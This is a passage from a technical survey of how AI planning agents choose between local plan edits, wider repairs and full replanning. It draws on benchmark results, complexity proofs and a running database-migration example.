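| AgentDebug | 86.1 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| Self-Critique | 87.3 | 70.0 | 68.5 |
| PIVOT, self-judged | 89.3 | 55.8 | 64.8 |
| PIVOT, oracle | 96.2 | 98.3 | 71.5 |

ReAct and SE-Agent had no outside feedback, so it is fair to compare them with the self-judged version, which beat ReAct in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark and SE-Agent in 13. AgentDebug and Self-Critique received outside feedback, but less than the oracle version, which Zhang and colleagues call an upper bound rather than a deployable method.

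The gap between the two versions of PIVOT was largest on the shopping tasks, where the self-judged version solved an average of 41% across the five models and the oracle version solved 90%. On the travel tasks, the gap was only about 5 points. The models could repair almost any shopping plan once they knew which requirement had failed, but they often didn't notice the failure themselves. So for an agent without a scoring program, noticing a mistake can be harder than fixing it.

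#### Where the errors arise

Zhang and colleagues examined failed travel plans in two ways. They first used fixed rules to check each plan against the user's request and the agent's own search results, and they found contradictory values in 27 of 112 failed runs. In all 27, the agent had found the correct value earlier but introduced the wrong one when it assembled the final itinerary.

The researchers also looked for the point at which an error becomes hard to undo. They kept the first few steps of a failed run, let a fixed model continue from there without feedback, and repeated this, keeping more steps each time. The last point from which the model still succeeded marks where the error was locked in. Of the 20 cases they could label, this point was in the middle of the run in 14, at the first step in four, and at the last step in only two.

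This suggests that correcting the final text is often too late, even though the mistake becomes visible only there. However, the evidence is thin, because there are only twenty cases and the researchers don't show that the 27 assembly errors were among those locked in earlier. A run may also look locked in because the model that took over made its own mistake. When Claude Opus 4.5 continued each run only once, its answer came within one step of the majority label in 63% of cases.

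The timing of the models' reasoning plausibly explains the assembly errors. With default settings, the Claude models did all their extended reasoning on the first turn, before they had any results, and 99.2% of the steps that produced a final plan involved none. Raising the limit on reasoning from 1,024 to 3,072 tokens brought no consistent improvement. PIVOT instead prompts the model to reason after it receives results and again before it answers.

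#### False corrections by other methods

A wrong diagnosis can make a good plan worse. SE-Agent includes a critic, a model call that flags faults in a run. With weak models, 99% of its flags were correct, but with the strongest only 49% were. Some decline is expected because a stronger model leaves fewer real faults to find. But on Claude Opus 4.6, the critic called for 95 corrections of things that weren't wrong, and 40 of those lowered the score. Repairs could also be too broad. When the critic flagged a flight, the rewritten itinerary had a better flight but lost attractions, meal times or workable transfers.

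Over 874 cases, AgentDebug attributed the failure to the first step 60.4% of the time and put 57.3% of failures into a single category. Of the corrections it wrote, 53% only repeated the category name, which gives an agent little to act on. The researchers ran all the rival methods in their own setup, and only AgentDebug had usable public code, so the original versions might perform differently.

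Each PIVOT diagnosis lists the broken requirement, where the violation appears in the run, the step that went wrong and what to do differently. With the same diagnosis, agents that continued from the existing run scored 5.6 points higher than agents that planned again from the user's request. But in several of the published examples, the agent found the violations and then rebuilt the itinerary from scratch instead of making a local repair.

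#### What each stage contributes

The researchers removed one stage at a time and measured the effect on the travel tasks, averaged over the five models:

| Stage removed | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Verify | 13.3 points |
| Plan | 11.4 points |
| Evolve | 10.8 points |
| Inspect | 4.2 points |

Removing Verify, the final check of the whole plan, lowered scores the most, even for the strongest model, while removing Inspect, the stage that locates the faulty step, lowered them the least. These losses don't measure what each stage would add on its own. Without Verify, four of the five models scored lower than with plain ReAct, and Opus 4.6 fell to 76.4, nearly 10 points below its ReAct score. So an agent that plans, inspects and rewrites but never checks the assembled result can do worse than one that makes no repairs.

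Zhang and colleagues note that a local repair can leave a plan in which the evidence supports every step but the total exceeds a budget. Edit A causes the same problem with minutes instead of money. PIVOT relies on Verify to detect this, which is a prompt for the same model to recheck the requirements. It doesn't give the model a list of which steps count towards which limit, or a program to add them up.

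## Choosing between a local edit, a wider repair and a new plan

An agent that knows which step is faulty and which steps depend on it still has to decide how much of the plan to change. It can edit one or two steps, rework a larger part, or make a new plan from the current state. Finding the repair that keeps the most of the old plan can take far more computation than planning afresh, even though most of the plan already exists. Whether to keep the old plan therefore depends largely on who relies on it.

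### Why repair can be harder than planning

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, mathematically compared the difficulty of reusing an old plan with that of generating a new one. In their model, a planning problem consists of facts, actions, a starting state and a goal. The actions have preconditions and effects but no durations. A repair problem adds an old plan, made for a different starting state or goal, and a number k. The task is to decide whether some plan solves the new problem and keeps at least k steps of the old plan.

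Whether a step counts as kept depends on the editing rules. Under the strictest rule that Nebel and Koehler consider, the agent may delete old steps but may add new ones only before or after those that remain. A looser rule also allows new steps in between, and under the loosest, the order of steps doesn't matter. In the table move, edit C keeps all five original steps if order doesn't matter but only four if it does, because the deletion now comes after the step that allows writes.

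Planning in this model is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, for instance with its square. Such problems may still take a very long time to solve. With 30 facts there are more than a billion (2³⁰) possible states, and a plan may have to pass through a large share of them.

Repair is PSPACE-complete too. It can't be easier than planning in general, because every planning problem is also a repair problem in which the old plan is empty and k is 0. Nor is it harder in general. A program can guess which old steps to keep and then guess the new plan one step at a time, checking each step as it goes. It only has to store the current state and its place among the old steps, so it needs little memory even for an enormous plan. (By a standard theorem, a program that makes no guesses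 can solve the same problems in polynomial memory.)

In the worst case, repairing a plan is hard even if the goal has barely changed. If a program could quickly repair any plan after the goal gained one condition, it could also plan quickly from scratch. It would start with an empty plan for an empty goal, add the real goal's conditions one at a time, and repair the plan after each. Since planning from scratch is hard, at least some of those repairs must be hard, whether or not the program tries to keep as much of the old plan as possible.

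Trying to keep as many old steps as possible can make repairing a plan harder than making a new one. Nebel and Koehler constructed planning problems that are solvable in polynomial time, but for which deciding whether k old steps can stay is NP-complete. That makes it as hard as deciding whether any choice of values makes a logical formula true, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that. Their proof encodes such a formula as a repair problem. The formula has m variables and consists of clauses, such as "x is true or y is false", which must all hold.

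Each of the m variables has two tokens, one marked "true" and one marked "false". The old plan removes all 2m tokens and then turns on m + 1 switches. The new goal is to record a value for each variable and record that every clause holds. The agent can make a record only while all the switches are on and a token that supports the record remains.

A new plan for this goal is easy to find. The agent turns on the switches, removes no tokens and records every clause, since each clause has support when both tokens for each variable are present. If the agent must instead keep all but m of the 3m + 1 old steps, it has to drop at least one of the two token-removing steps for each variable. This uses up all m deletions and leaves exactly one token per variable, so the agent can record every clause only if those tokens make the formula true. It also can't record every clause before removing the tokens,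 because the switches come on at the end of the old plan, and turning them all on earlier would require dropping m + 1 old steps, one more than the limit.

The result also holds when the old and new goals differ by a single fact. Nebel and Koehler show this by adding one fact to the old goal and giving the agent one action that makes that fact true and has the complete set of records as its precondition. They didn't find a similar example under the rule that ignores order, which is the closest of the three rules to the plan distance.

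Finding the largest part of the old plan that can stay is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as planning, even if the agent leaves filling the gaps for a second stage. A set of old steps can stay only if some sequence of new steps would complete the plan around them, and checking whether such a sequence exists is itself a planning problem.

All these results concern the worst case, so they don't show how often hard cases arise. For a plan as short as the table move, an agent can try many edits. Nebel and Koehler also tested SPA, a program that adapts old plans, on problems with stacks of eight blocks. When the old and new problems differed only in the number of blocks, adapting a plan never took longer than making a new one. When their starting arrangements were less alike, adapting sometimes took more than five times as long. The researchers didn't use SPA's special rules for stacking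 blocks, which would have made it faster.

Some researchers have concluded that keeping as many steps as possible makes sense only when changing the plan has a downside of its own. If the agent only needs a plan quickly, it should treat the old one as a starting point and keep whatever parts help.

### The people and programs that rely on a plan

Changing a plan often causes problems, because people may have approved the old one and others may have built on it. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, also note that if the planner's model of the world is incomplete, someone may have to run new simulations to make up for what the model leaves out. Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020), in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, add that people find it confusing when a trivial disruption leads to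 a radically different plan.

In practice, repair preserves much more of a plan than replanning does. A repair program that Fox and colleagues built on an existing planner, LPG, did this and also found new plans more efficiently. In one set of their delivery problems, quoted by Tewari, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's opening actions, while replanning changed 66.0%. Changes at the start of a plan leave other people the least time to adjust. In some cases only 15–20% of the original plan survived replanning, and the advantage of repair grew with the size of the problem.

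The program could only handle changes that came before the plan started to run. Goldman and colleagues extended it to plans that break partway through, and compared it with a repair program of their own on more than 700 problems from three domains. They too found that repair was generally faster than replanning and changed less of the plan. These findings are consistent with Nebel and Koehler's results, which allow repair to be faster on ordinary problems.

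#### Similar plans can break more promises

A new plan can closely resemble the old one and still break a promise that people relied on. Suppose the company has told customers that they can save changes again 37 minutes after the table move begins. Edit A keeps all five steps in order and adds only one, but it delays that moment to minute 52. Edit C has twice the plan distance of Edit A and still allows writes at minute 37. Edit A would therefore break the promise even if the company dropped its 45-minute limit on the read-only period.

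Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati argue that an agent should record such commitments as goals for the new plan, with a penalty for each one it fails to meet. They tested the idea in a simulated warehouse where forklifts and transports carried packages to a packing station. Packages fell off at random and vehicles broke down. They generated 48 problems with 1 to 12 packages and had the same planner solve each in three ways: as quickly as possible, with as many of the old actions as possible, and with as few broken commitments as possible.

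Each method did best on the measure it was designed to optimize and poorly on the others. Planning from scratch was faster by orders of magnitude. The plans that kept the most old actions generally broke the most commitments, even more than plans made from scratch, partly because the few actions the planner replaced could be the ones other agents needed. An action that stayed in the plan could also no longer have the same effect, because the state of the world had changed.

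The experiment covers only one planner and one domain, which the researchers designed themselves, and it gives every commitment the same weight. The researchers also counted certain facts from the old plan as commitments, such as a particular forklift holding a particular package, although no one had promised them and other agents may not have needed them. Still, the result shows that keeping the steps of a plan doesn't guarantee that an agent is keeping its commitments.

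### Three ways of revising a travel plan

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared replanning, repair and local editing on the same travel plans. In each case, a flight, a hotel or an attraction became unavailable after the traveller had accepted the itinerary. A valid revision had to avoid whatever was unavailable and still satisfy the traveller's requests, the budget, and the constraints of time and place.

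The researchers used 500 cases with one disruption, and 375 of them had a valid revision. In the other 125, the traveller had insisted on the hotel that was no longer available, so the agent had to report the conflict instead of quietly booking another hotel. Another 200 cases had two or three disruptions at once, and all of those had a valid revision.

The three methods differ in how much of the itinerary they can change:

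- **Replanning with a solver:** A language model extracts the traveller's requirements in one call. A fixed program then uses the constraint solver Z3 to build a complete itinerary, and makes no attempt to keep the old one.
- **Hierarchical repair:** A planning program called IPyHOPPER, which uses no language model, replaces the smallest part of the plan around the failure and moves to a larger part if that doesn't work.
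- **Local editing:** A language model adds, replaces or deletes individual items and leaves the rest alone. It gets two rounds for one disruption, three for two and four for three.

The researchers ran the two methods that need a language model with Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash.

| Method | One disruption: repaired | One disruption: correctly refused | One disruption: overall | Several at once: repaired |
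|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, Gemini | 96.0% | 100% | 97.0% | 93.0% |
| Solver, DeepSeek | 90.1% | 68.0% | 84.6% | 85.5% |
| Solver, Qwen | 88.5% | 98.4% | 91.0% | 84.0% |
| Hierarchical repair | 95.7% | 100% | 96.8% | 89.0% |
| Local editing, Gemini | 83.7% | 100% | 87.8% | 67.0% |
| Local editing, DeepSeek | 84.8% | 100% | 88.6% | 75.5% |
| Local editing, Qwen | 73.3% | 48.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% |

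With one disruption, the best solver configuration and hierarchical repair succeeded almost equally often, 485 and 484 times out of 500, but hierarchical repair preserved much more of the plan. The solver's successful revisions changed an average of 6.6 items and kept about 65% of the itinerary, while hierarchical repair changed one item and kept 93%. The gap was just as large on the 346 cases that both methods repaired, so it didn't come from one method succeeding on easier cases.

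With several disruptions, the solver changed about nine items and kept 57% of the itinerary, while local editing and hierarchical repair changed just over two and kept 86–87%. Local editing preserved as much as hierarchical repair when it worked, but it worked less often. With Gemini, local editing's overall success rate fell from 87.8% with one disruption to 67.0% with several. The 87.8% includes correct refusals, and on cases with a valid revision the rate fell from 83.7% to 67.0%.

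The decline was steepest when all three kinds of booking failed together:

| Failed at once (50 cases each) | Solver, Gemini | Hierarchical repair | Local editing, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight and hotel | 47 | 47 | 46 |
| Flight and attraction | 44 | 41 | 36 |
| Hotel and attraction | 49 | 49 | 33 |
| All three | 46 | 41 | 19 |

Some of this decline is specific to the model. With DeepSeek, local editing repaired 32 of the 50 cases in which everything failed. It also repaired 46 of the cases in which the flight and the attraction failed, more than any other configuration did.

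With one disruption, local editing used 17 to 24 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) as the solver method did with the same model. Hierarchical repair used no tokens. In the 200 cases with several disruptions, it took a median of 2.3 seconds but reached its 300-second limit 12 times. The other 188 cases averaged about 2.4 seconds, so switching to the solver after a much shorter limit would probably have lost few repairs.

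Yuan and colleagues list several reasons not to read these results as a general ranking. Besides differing in the scope of their changes, the methods received different feedback, chose from different candidates and had different budgets, so local editing might do better with more rounds. The groups of disruptions use different itineraries and aren't matched for difficulty, so the third failure may not have brought the score down to 19. The refusal test covers only one kind of conflict. Some of the records come from reruns after technical errors, and the raw data for local editing with Qwen are missing.

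The solver kept little of the old itinerary because it wasn't set up to minimize changes. Its objective could be Saetti and Scala's definition of the best repair, which is the plan closest to the original among those that solve the problem. An agent could then search all valid plans and still keep most bookings, though the search might take longer.

### A threshold between repairing and replanning

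Tewari offers a rule for the choice: repair shallow damage, replan after deep damage, and stop when neither is worth its cost. Depth, written d, is the share of the plan's steps that lie in the footprint of the failure. The agent compares three values:

repair = V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ · D_R(d)

new plan = V − c_P − σ · D_P

stop = W

V is the value of finishing with the best plan now available. Δ is the value the agent loses because a repaired plan may be worse than that one. c_R and c_P are the effort needed to produce a repair and a new plan, and D_R and D_P are how far the repaired plan and the new plan are from the old one. σ is the loss that each unit of distance causes for the people and programs that rely on the plan. W is the value of stopping, which includes handing the task to a person.

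Deeper damage takes more work to repair, while a new plan takes the same work at any depth. The value of repairing therefore falls as the depth d rises and the value of replanning doesn't, so the two values cross at most once, at the threshold. If σ is high enough, they never cross, and repair is better than replanning at any depth.

For his illustrations, Tewari uses an imaginary plan with 30 steps and a value of 40. A new plan costs 3 to make and lies at a distance of 24 from the old one. When half of the plan is damaged, a repair costs 2.6 to make, loses 2.8 in quality and lies at a distance of 3.75. If changes are free, the repair is worth 34.6 and the new plan 37, so the agent should replan. At a price of 0.25 per unit of distance, the repair is worth 33.6 and the new plan only 31, so the agent should keep the old plan and repair it. The two are equal when σ is

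(2.83 + 2.61 − 3) / (24 − 3.75) ≈ 0.12

Tewari calls this the stability price at which a worse repaired plan becomes worth keeping. With the same formulas and a value of 30 for stopping, the whole policy depends on σ as follows:

| Price per unit of distance | Repair when the footprint has | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 9 of 30 steps | Replan |
| 0.25 | up to 19 of 30 steps | Replan |
| 0.30 | up to 20 of 30 steps | Stop |

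In the last row, a new plan would be worth only 29.8, less than stopping.

Language-model agents can write a new plan with very little effort. Under this rule, as that effort approaches zero, an agent that doesn't penalize changes to the plan will replan after almost every disturbance, unless small repairs also take no effort. This is best for the agent's own objective, but it shifts the work to whoever has to review the plan or coordinate with it.

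If a company fully reviews a plan after any change, the review takes the same effort for a repair as for a new plan, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the repair. Only penalties that grow with the number of changes favor the repair. When a plan breaks repeatedly, Tewari adds a penalty for each earlier repair, assuming that a much-patched plan is harder to adapt. Under that assumption, the agent should repair for a while and then rebuild, provided the accumulated penalty can grow large enough.

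Measuring the damage also takes effort, so it is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. An agent that already knows the damage is deep can replan without measuring it.

Tewari has not fitted this model to data. A program checked the mathematics on thousands of random examples, but nobody has tested the rule on working agents. Tewari compares the model with the results of Fox and colleagues and of Yuan and colleagues, and finds the same general pattern, in which replanning does better than hierarchical repair only when several things fail and the replanner is strong. But he used his own judgement to place those experiments on his chart. Success rates alone could hardly have been enough to fit the model, because it also needs a value for σ, which each organisation has to choose.

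The rule also doesn't account for shared limits. In the table move, the footprint of step 4 is one step out of five, so the rule favours repair for most reasonable costs. Repair is a sound choice there, but the rule doesn't distinguish edit A from edit C, so the agent has to rule out invalid repairs before applying it.

### A procedure for the choice

The evidence supports starting small, as long as the agent is able to widen the repair and has a clear point at which it gives up. A workable procedure has five steps:

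1. **List what others rely on.** Record each commitment as a fact, such as "writes allowed by minute 37", and note whether it is binding or has a price. Do the same for steps that only a person may change.
2. **Look for a small edit.** Use the list of spare minutes, money or space to rule out edits that can't fit. Accept an edit only if the whole plan then satisfies every hard constraint and binding commitment.
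3. **Widen the repair.** If no small edit passes, include other steps that draw on the exhausted limit, and then the larger task around the failure. Start here if several things have failed at once. Set a limit on time or attempts.
4. **Make a new plan.** Do this when the wider repair fails or reaches its limit, or straight away if the damage is deep and nobody depends on the old plan. If people do depend on it, ask the planner for the closest valid plan, or compare the new plan with the best repair at the agreed price for changes.
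5. **Hand the problem to a person.** The agent should do this if no valid plan exists, if it runs out of time, or if every valid plan breaks a binding commitment or needs approval that it doesn't have. It should also ask if the choice turns on a constraint with two plausible readings.

When the agent hands the problem to a person, it should report whether it has proved that no valid plan exists or has only failed to find one. Yuan and colleagues count these as different outcomes. More computing time may be enough after a failed search, but if no valid plan exists, someone has to give up a requirement, and the agent shouldn't make that choice for the user.

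The table move needs a new plan if the company makes its fallback rule binding, so that the old table must stay up to date until the comparison has succeeded. Customers then can't make changes until the comparison is over. Copying takes 30 minutes, comparing takes 15 and allowing writes takes 1, so the table is read-only for 46 minutes even if the agent switches traffic during the comparison and deletes the old table afterwards. No arrangement of these steps meets the 45-minute limit.

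The agent can ask the company to choose between one more minute of read-only service, the risk in edit C and a review of a different method, such as forwarding every write to both servers. It should ask before step 1, because time spent waiting for an answer counts towards the limit once the service is read-only. If the agent discovers the problem during the copying, it can discard the copy and allow writes to the old table again while it waits.

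## Making the edit and repeating it

After an agent decides how much of a plan to change, a repair procedure produces the new steps. Some procedures then check the whole revised plan against every stated requirement, while others check only the part they rewrote. The difference matters most when a plan needs several repairs, because a later repair can undo an earlier one.

### Repair as planning with a price on changes

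Saetti and Scala define the best repair as the plan closest to the old one that solves the problem, and they find it with an ordinary planner. Their program rewrites the planning problem so that a plan's total cost equals its plan distance from the old plan, which makes the lowest-cost plan the closest one. Using a step from the old plan costs 0. Adding a step that the old plan lacks costs 1, and so does repeating a step more often than the old plan did. Once the new plan is complete, the planner must also account for every old step it left out, at a cost of 1 each.

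In their example, an agent on a grid has to walk from (4, 0) to a key at (0, 3). Its plan has seven moves, but after the first it stands at (3, 0) in front of an unexpected wall. One new route runs along the bottom of the grid and up the left side. It takes six moves and keeps only the last move of the old plan, so it adds five moves and omits six, for a distance of 5 + 6 = 11. Another route steps back, goes around the wall and rejoins the old route for its last four moves. It adds four moves and omits three, for a distance of 4 + 3 = 7. The program chooses this second route, even though it takes eight moves.

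Saetti and Scala proved that the rewritten problem has a solution exactly when the original has one, and that its lowest-cost solution is a closest valid plan. The guarantee covers the whole plan because the planner checks every precondition and the goal, but it applies only to constraints included in the problem. If the problem left out durations, for example, the planner would choose edit A in the table move, at a cost of 1.

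An agent could first convert the read-only limit into preconditions, as Bonassi and colleagues do, and then penalize changes to the plan. The preconditions would rule out every plan at distance 1, because copying, comparing and allowing writes together take 46 minutes. The lowest penalty for a valid plan would be 2, for edit C or a reordering of it. This needs a planner that can handle numbers and keeps searching until it finds the plan with the lowest penalty.

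The search is often practical. Saetti and Scala made 694 repair problems from a planning competition by executing one, two or five random actions before the repair. With planners that guarantee an optimal plan, repair solved more problems than replanning did when there were one or two random actions, and fewer when there were five. The repaired plans were very often at least ten times closer to the old plan than the replanned ones. A later version of the program accepts several approved plans and finds the valid plan closest to any of them.

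### Redoing the smallest enclosing task

A hierarchical planner starts from one large task, such as moving the table, and splits it into smaller tasks until only executable steps remain. Each way of splitting a task is called a method, and the finished plan is a tree with the steps as its leaves. If a step fails, a repair program can redo the smallest task that contains it, and move up to a larger task if that doesn't work.

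In *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025) examined three programs and proved that they accept different repairs. IPyHOPPER, which was also in the travel comparison, finds a new way to do the task directly above the failed step. It then simulates the rest of the plan, and if another step fails, it starts a new repair there. SHOPFIXER, by Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, keeps a graph of causal links and uses it to find steps that will fail. REWRITE plans the whole task again and requires the new plan to begin with exactly the steps the agent has already carried out.

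All three check the steps after the repaired part, so none returns a plan in which the repair has broken a later step's precondition. SHOPFIXER also checks the preconditions of methods, which state when a particular way of doing a task is allowed. IPyHOPPER doesn't recheck these in the parts of the plan it doesn't change. Suppose the company allows its cleanup method only outside business hours, and a repair delays the cleanup into business hours. IPyHOPPER could keep the deletion step as long as it can still run, whereas SHOPFIXER would look for another method.

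REWRITE has the strictest definition of a valid repair. Suppose a task consists of steps a, b and c, and after a and b the agent finds that c can't run. Another method does the same task with steps a′, b′ and c′. IPyHOPPER and SHOPFIXER accept the sequence a, b, a′, b′, c′. REWRITE rejects it if no combination of methods produces that whole sequence.

In one test, a satellite's instrument lost its calibration just before an observation. The obvious repair was to calibrate it again, but REWRITE reported that the problem was unsolvable. The methods always followed a calibration with an observation, so no regular plan contained two calibrations in a row.

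The researchers injected one random disturbance into each run and stopped the repair after 300 seconds. The tasks involved satellites that photograph targets, rovers that explore a planet, and a factory that fills orders (Openstacks).

| Program | Satellites | Rovers | Openstacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPyHOPPER | All repaired | 97 failures | Nearly all repaired |
| SHOPFIXER | All repaired | 35 failures | All repaired |
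| REWRITE | 60–85% repaired | 99 failures | All repaired |

On the rover problems, 78 of IPyHOPPER's failures were timeouts. REWRITE timed out only twice, and in the other 97 cases it proved that no repair met its definition.

These domains have no budgets or deadlines. A program that restarts a task can respect such a limit only if the current state records what the agent has already used. If the copying tool in the table move fails after 20 minutes and the agent starts again with another tool, the new attempt needs another 36 read-only minutes. The total is 56, but a program that counts only the new steps would count 36 and accept the plan.

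### Edits that follow from an action model

When a precondition fails, the action model often determines the repair. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to household robots. A language model writes a plan, and a program runs it through a model of the house until a step fails. If the robot is too far from a cup to grasp it, the program inserts a step that moves the robot there. If the cup is in a closed cabinet, the program inserts steps to go to the cabinet and open it. After each edit, it runs the whole plan again. It returns a failure to the language model only if no edit follows from the action model, and the language model gets about five attempts in all.

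The program also checks the goal and a set of safety rules. The robot has to close every container it opens and switch off every dangerous appliance it turns on. These rules are plan-wide constraints, because the robot can close a cabinet at any step after the one that opens it. If a repair opens a cabinet and no later step closes it, the program finds the omission at the next check and adds a closing step. If an instruction contains several tasks, the program joins their plans and checks the combined run. It first tries the order with the least travel, then moves to the next order if one task interferes with another.

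Wang and colleagues measured how much the program's own edits contributed. On 100 long household tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B had these results:

| Method | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 41.2% | 1.0 |
| Model revises after each reported failure | 76.4% | 2.7 |
| Program makes its own edits only | 76.2% | 1.0 |
| Both | 91.8% | 1.5 |

Stronger models benefited too. On 100 instructions with several tasks each, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 24.6% of cases alone and 99.2% with the program.

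The rules cover duties such as closing a door, but not budgets or time limits. In the table move, the program would produce edit A by inserting the comparison before the deletion, because the deletion's precondition requires it. If the validator then reported 51 read-only minutes against a limit of 45, the program would have no missing precondition from which to work out an edit, so the problem would go back to the language model.

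Two other weaknesses lie outside the repair itself. The program checks plans against a goal that another model has extracted from the instruction. In the larger test of 500 instructions, 38 failures remained, and 21 of them arose when that extraction stage identified the objects. The published pseudocode also has no step that stops the robot if the plan is still invalid after the last attempt. An agent that handles a company's data would need such a step.

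### Checking only the repaired part

*SAGE*, which confines each repair to the subgoal that failed, checks much less of the plan. Its repair procedure has five steps:

1. Replay the completed steps in a simple model to work out the current state.
2. Find the subgoal to which the failed step belongs.
3. Have the language model rewrite the rest of that subgoal.
4. Check the preconditions of the new steps, and give the model one more attempt if any of them fails.
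5. Append the later subgoals unchanged.

The procedure doesn't check the second attempt or whether the later subgoals still work. The language model can't easily allow for the later subgoals either, because its input consists of only the failed subgoal, the current state, the failed step, the reason for the failure and some examples. Suppose the new steps leave a plate in the robot's hand and the next subgoal begins with picking up a cup. Each new step is valid, but the robot needs an empty hand to pick up the cup.

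The agent can also run its checker just before each step. That would stop the robot from trying to pick up the cup, and the agent could then make another repair. But a check this late can't recover time or money that earlier steps have used. The checker's state doesn't include time, money or the goal. It contains only where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, what is open and what is switched on.

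The recovery tests can't show how often a local repair damages the rest of a plan, because each run had only one injected failure and every method recovered every time. In a separate benchmark of 305 household tasks, turning on the precondition checker removed redundant steps with every model, but the plans were no more likely to achieve their goals.

The checker takes about 0.008 milliseconds per plan on a small onboard computer, so it could be extended to run over the later subgoals after every repair. To reject edit A, it would also need to keep a running total of read-only minutes.

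### When one repair undoes another

Suppose the agent repairing the table move hears about only one problem at a time:

| Round | Complaint | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent deletes the old table without a comparison | Insert the comparison | Read-only for 51 minutes |
| 2 | The read-only period is too long | Delete the comparison | The original plan, with its hazard |
| 3 | The agent deletes the old table without a comparison | Insert the comparison | Read-only for 51 minutes |

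Each edit resolves the complaint that prompted it, and the agent could repeat this forever. After round 2, the plan's distance from the original is 0, so this repair would score perfectly on a measure of stability.

The simplest defence is to report every constraint in every round, including those the plan already meets. The agent would then see in round 2 that the comparison has to stay and that the whole job still has 8 minutes to spare, which suggests moving the comparison out of the read-only period.

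*LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of reporting too little. In its experiment, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, revised travel plans in a loop. When the loop covered only the budget, the share of commonsense requirements that the plans met fell from 88.9% to 81.1%. When it covered all constraints, the share rose to 91.9%.

The share of plans that met every requirement rose in both cases, to 35% with budget revision and 45% with full revision. By this measure, repairing the budget alone still helped more plans than it harmed. The size of the gain is uncertain because the researchers report two starting values, 25% in one comparison and 20% in the other, for what they describe as the same unrevised baseline.

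Their loop stops after five rounds, after 300 seconds, or when a round improves the plan's score by less than five points. It also stops once the plan scores at least 75 out of 100 overall and at least 60 in each category. A plan exactly on budget gets 90 points for its budget, and this score falls gradually to 0 for an overrun of more than 30%. A plan slightly over budget may therefore pass. That is reasonable if the budget is a preference, but a hard limit needs a separate test that no score can override.

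Another defence is to keep a list of the plans already tried. GAVEL's repair program starts its list with the original plan and ends the round of automatic edits if one of them would produce a plan on the list. In the table move, it would detect the repetition in round 2. A language model can describe the same plan in different words, so the list should store the steps in a standard form.

Edits can also make a plan worse, so GAVEL keeps the best version found so far. It ranks plans by whether every step can run, then whether they reach the goal, then whether they are safe, and then how far the robot has to travel. An unsafe plan that reaches the goal therefore ranks above a safe one that doesn't. This order is acceptable for choosing which plan to repair next, but it would be dangerous for choosing which plan to execute.

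### Accepting only edits that break nothing

A stricter defence is to reject any edit that breaks a requirement the plan already met. Let F(π) be the set of stated requirements that plan π violates. The agent accepts an edited plan π′ only if

F(π′) ⊊ F(π)

which means that π′ violates nothing new and at least one old violation is gone. If the original plan violates m requirements, the agent can accept at most m edits. If it also gives up after r rejected edits in a row, it considers at most m · r edits in total. The process is certain to end, and no accepted plan is worse than the one before it.

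But the rule can leave the agent stuck. The original table move violates one requirement, that a comparison has to come before the deletion. Suppose the agent can add, remove or move only one step at a time. Inserting the comparison anywhere between the copying and the deletion breaks the 45-minute limit, and removing the deletion leaves the old table in place. Moving the deletion to the end or adding a snapshot breaks no other requirement, but neither fixes the violation, so the rule rejects both. The agent finds no acceptable edit, even though edit C is valid.

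The agent could reach edit C if it also accepted edits that leave the set of violations unchanged:

| Plan after each edit | Read-only period | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 min | No comparison before deletion |
| Move the deletion after step 5 | 34 min | No comparison before deletion |
| Add a snapshot after the copying | 36 min | No comparison before deletion |
| Add the comparison after step 5, before the deletion | 36 min | None |

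With this looser rule, the agent could also move the deletion back and forth forever. To avoid this, it would have to remember the plans it had tried, and the search could still take a long time. Alternatively, the agent can keep the strict rule and widen the edit. If it proposes all three changes together, the rule compares only the original plan with edit C and accepts the result. This is a good reason to widen a repair after several failures instead of asking for another small edit.

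The strict rule also doesn't account for how close a plan is to a limit. Suppose three repairs each add 3 minutes to the original read-only period, bringing it to exactly the 45-minute limit. The agent accepts all three, but then has to reject any edit that adds even one minute, although the earlier edits used up the time. If the agent updates its list of spare minutes after each repair, it can tell when little time is left.

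#### Keeping old goals during a run

If a new requirement arrives while a plan is running, the agent has to take into account what has already happened. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this problem for goals in temporal logic on finite runs. The agent needs a strategy that satisfies the new goal from that point on and the original goal over the whole run, including the part already executed.

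Their method turns each goal into an automaton, a machine that reads the run one state at a time and tracks what remains to be done. When a new goal arrives, the program leaves the original goal's automaton in its current state and combines it with an automaton for the new goal. It then searches for a strategy that satisfies both goals, whatever the environment does.

Suppose the comparison in the table move has succeeded, and the company then asks the agent to notify its customers before the job ends. The automaton for the ordering rule already records the comparison, so the agent doesn't have to repeat it. If the agent had deleted the old table without a comparison, the program would report that no strategy exists.

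Such a report is part of the guarantee. The method never drops an old goal to make room for a new one, and it leaves any conflict for someone else to resolve. The logic has no numbers, so a limit on minutes would have to be expressed as true-or-false facts. In the worst case, computation time is doubly exponential in the length of the goals, although the researchers note that this is rare in practice.

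### How much several rounds can gain

Repeated repair can help considerably when a validator checks the whole plan. In *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B to write and revise plans. After each revision, the validator VAL replays the plan from the start. If the plan fails, a program uses causal links to produce a critique, which shows that no step supplies a needed condition, that the step supplying it comes too late, or that another step makes it false before it is needed. The revision model then inserts, deletes, replaces or reorders steps.

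The researchers tested this on 480 problems from eight standard planning domains:

| Revision rounds | Problems solved | Share |
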